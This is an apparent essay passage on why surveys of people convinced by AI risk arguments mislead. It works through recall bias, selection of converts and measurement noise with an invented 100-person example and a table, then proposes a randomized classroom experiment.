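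### Asking what convinced someone

Apart Research summarised its survey of about 70 people on AI risk arguments as "what converted you". A list of the arguments that converts remember would be poor evidence of which arguments change people's minds, though it would be useful to anyone who teaches the arguments.

People can't observe what they would believe if they had never heard an argument, so they have to guess. Graham and Coppock's results show that such guesses can be badly wrong even when someone read a single piece of information only a minute earlier. Beliefs about AI usually form over months, through conversations, news, chatbot use and friends' opinions. Someone looking back will probably pick a cause that is easy to remember and sounds like a good reason. "I read about instrumental incentives" sounds better than "My flatmate was worried, and I trust her", even if the flatmate had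 more influence. Such accounts are therefore likely to overstate the influence of arguments and understate that of other people.

The causes of a change in belief may also be impossible to separate. A researcher might read an essay on the alignment problem in 2021 and forget about it, then remember it when ChatGPT comes out and become worried. Neither the essay nor ChatGPT would have convinced her alone, so she could truthfully name either as the cause.

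A survey of converts also leaves out people who heard an argument and weren't convinced, so it can't show which arguments are most persuasive, even if everyone's memory is perfect. Suppose 50 converts name a famous argument and 10 name an obscure one. If 5,000 people had heard the famous argument and only 100 had heard the obscure one, the famous argument converted 1% of its audience and the obscure one 10%.

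To find out which argument is more persuasive, researchers have to assign arguments at random, as Field and AI Impacts did, and use bigger groups. Surveys like Apart's could still help them choose which arguments to test, and may also suggest influences no one had thought of testing, such as a particular friend group or a disturbing conversation with a chatbot.

### A hundred people who don't change their minds

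People can answer the same question differently at different times without changing their minds. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans more than once. Most changes in their answers appeared to be short-term shifts or measurement error rather than lasting changes.

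In an invented example, a hundred people listen to a talk about AI risk that has no effect on any of them. They answer the same question before and after the talk by choosing one of seven ranges. For each person, the range that best matches their real belief is somewhere in the middle of the scale. Each time they answer, they have a 60% chance of picking that range, a 20% chance of picking the one above and a 20% chance of picking the one below.

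A person seems to have become more worried if the second answer is higher than the first. This can happen in three ways:

- They go from one range too low to the right one (0.2 × 0.6 = 12%).
- They go from the right range to one too high (0.6 × 0.2 = 12%).
- They go from one too low to one too high (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

So we would expect 28 people to give a higher answer the second time, 28 to give a lower one, and 44 to give the same answer. An organiser who reported only that "28% of the audience became more worried" would be drawing a false conclusion from accurate data.

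A control group of 100 other people who hear a talk on a different subject would also produce about 28 rises and 28 falls, so the apparent effect disappears when the organiser compares the groups. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the AI talk had really moved 20 listeners up by one range.

| | AI talk, nobody persuaded | Control group | AI talk, 20 persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
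| Higher second answer | 28 | 28 | 37 |
| Same answer | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Lower second answer | 28 | 28 | 23 |
| Average change, in ranges | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

When the talk persuades 20 people out of 100 to move up by one range, only 9 more people give a higher second answer than in the control group. Many of the 20 would have given a higher second answer anyway, and for some of the others a random drop cancels the real rise. Counting the people who went up therefore understates the talk's effect, even after subtracting the control group. The average does reflect the full effect, since it rises by 0.2 ranges.

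These are expected numbers, and a real audience would differ from them by chance. With 100 people in each group, the number who went up could easily differ by a dozen between groups even if neither talk had any effect.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the Harvard talk, where 29 people's answers rose and 6 people's fell. If all 6 falls were random variation, about 6 of the rises probably were too, which would leave around 23 people whose answers rose for some other reason.

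Random wobble in people's answers can also mislead an organiser who looks only at those who seemed most sceptical at first. Some of them gave a first answer that was lower than their real belief. Their second answers will be higher on average even if the talk had no effect, so the talk will seem to have worked especially well on sceptics. Comparing the sceptical group with people in the control group who gave equally low first answers corrects this error too.

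### Features of a more reliable study

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* has part of what is needed to measure a change of belief. It assigned about 3,000 people to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random, and invited them back about a month later to see whether they were still convinced. But people who volunteer to read essays for a blog may be unusual, and asking how convinced they are after reading doesn't show what they believed before.

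A stronger study could use a large introductory course that students take for other reasons. Suppose 500 students are enrolled and the university gives three classes to the experiment.

1. A researcher who doesn't teach the course asks students to type in the probability of extinction from AI by a stated year, among similar questions about nuclear war and pandemics. One fifth of the students, chosen at random, skip this survey.
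2. The researcher randomly assigns half of the students to three classes on AI risk and half to three classes on pandemics, with the same teachers and equally vivid material.
3. Everyone answers the same questions after the last class, using a code instead of a name and without a teacher in the room.
4. Only then do students say how they would have answered without the classes, and what they think influenced them.
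5. The researcher repeats the questions with both groups six months later.

Comparing students who skip the first survey with those who take it shows whether answering it affects later answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes a widely cited recommendation to question people both before and after a treatment whenever possible, for resting on only six experiments, mostly with people used to taking surveys. If students stick to their first answers, as some of Field's readers may have done, the surveys would understate the arguments' effect.

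The pandemic classes serve the same purpose as the dummy argument about music in the AI Impacts polls and the class about aliens that one of Anders's critics wanted. The researcher can also compare students' guesses in step 4 with the measured difference between the groups. If the guesses are fairly accurate, organisers could put more trust in alumni surveys that have no earlier answers for comparison.

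The write-up should give the average change in each group, how many students' answers rose and how many fell, and the highest and lowest results possible given the missing answers. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points between the groups at the end of the classes if 200 students per group answered both surveys, their answers varied as much as those of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, and the correlation between students' first and second answers was 0.8.
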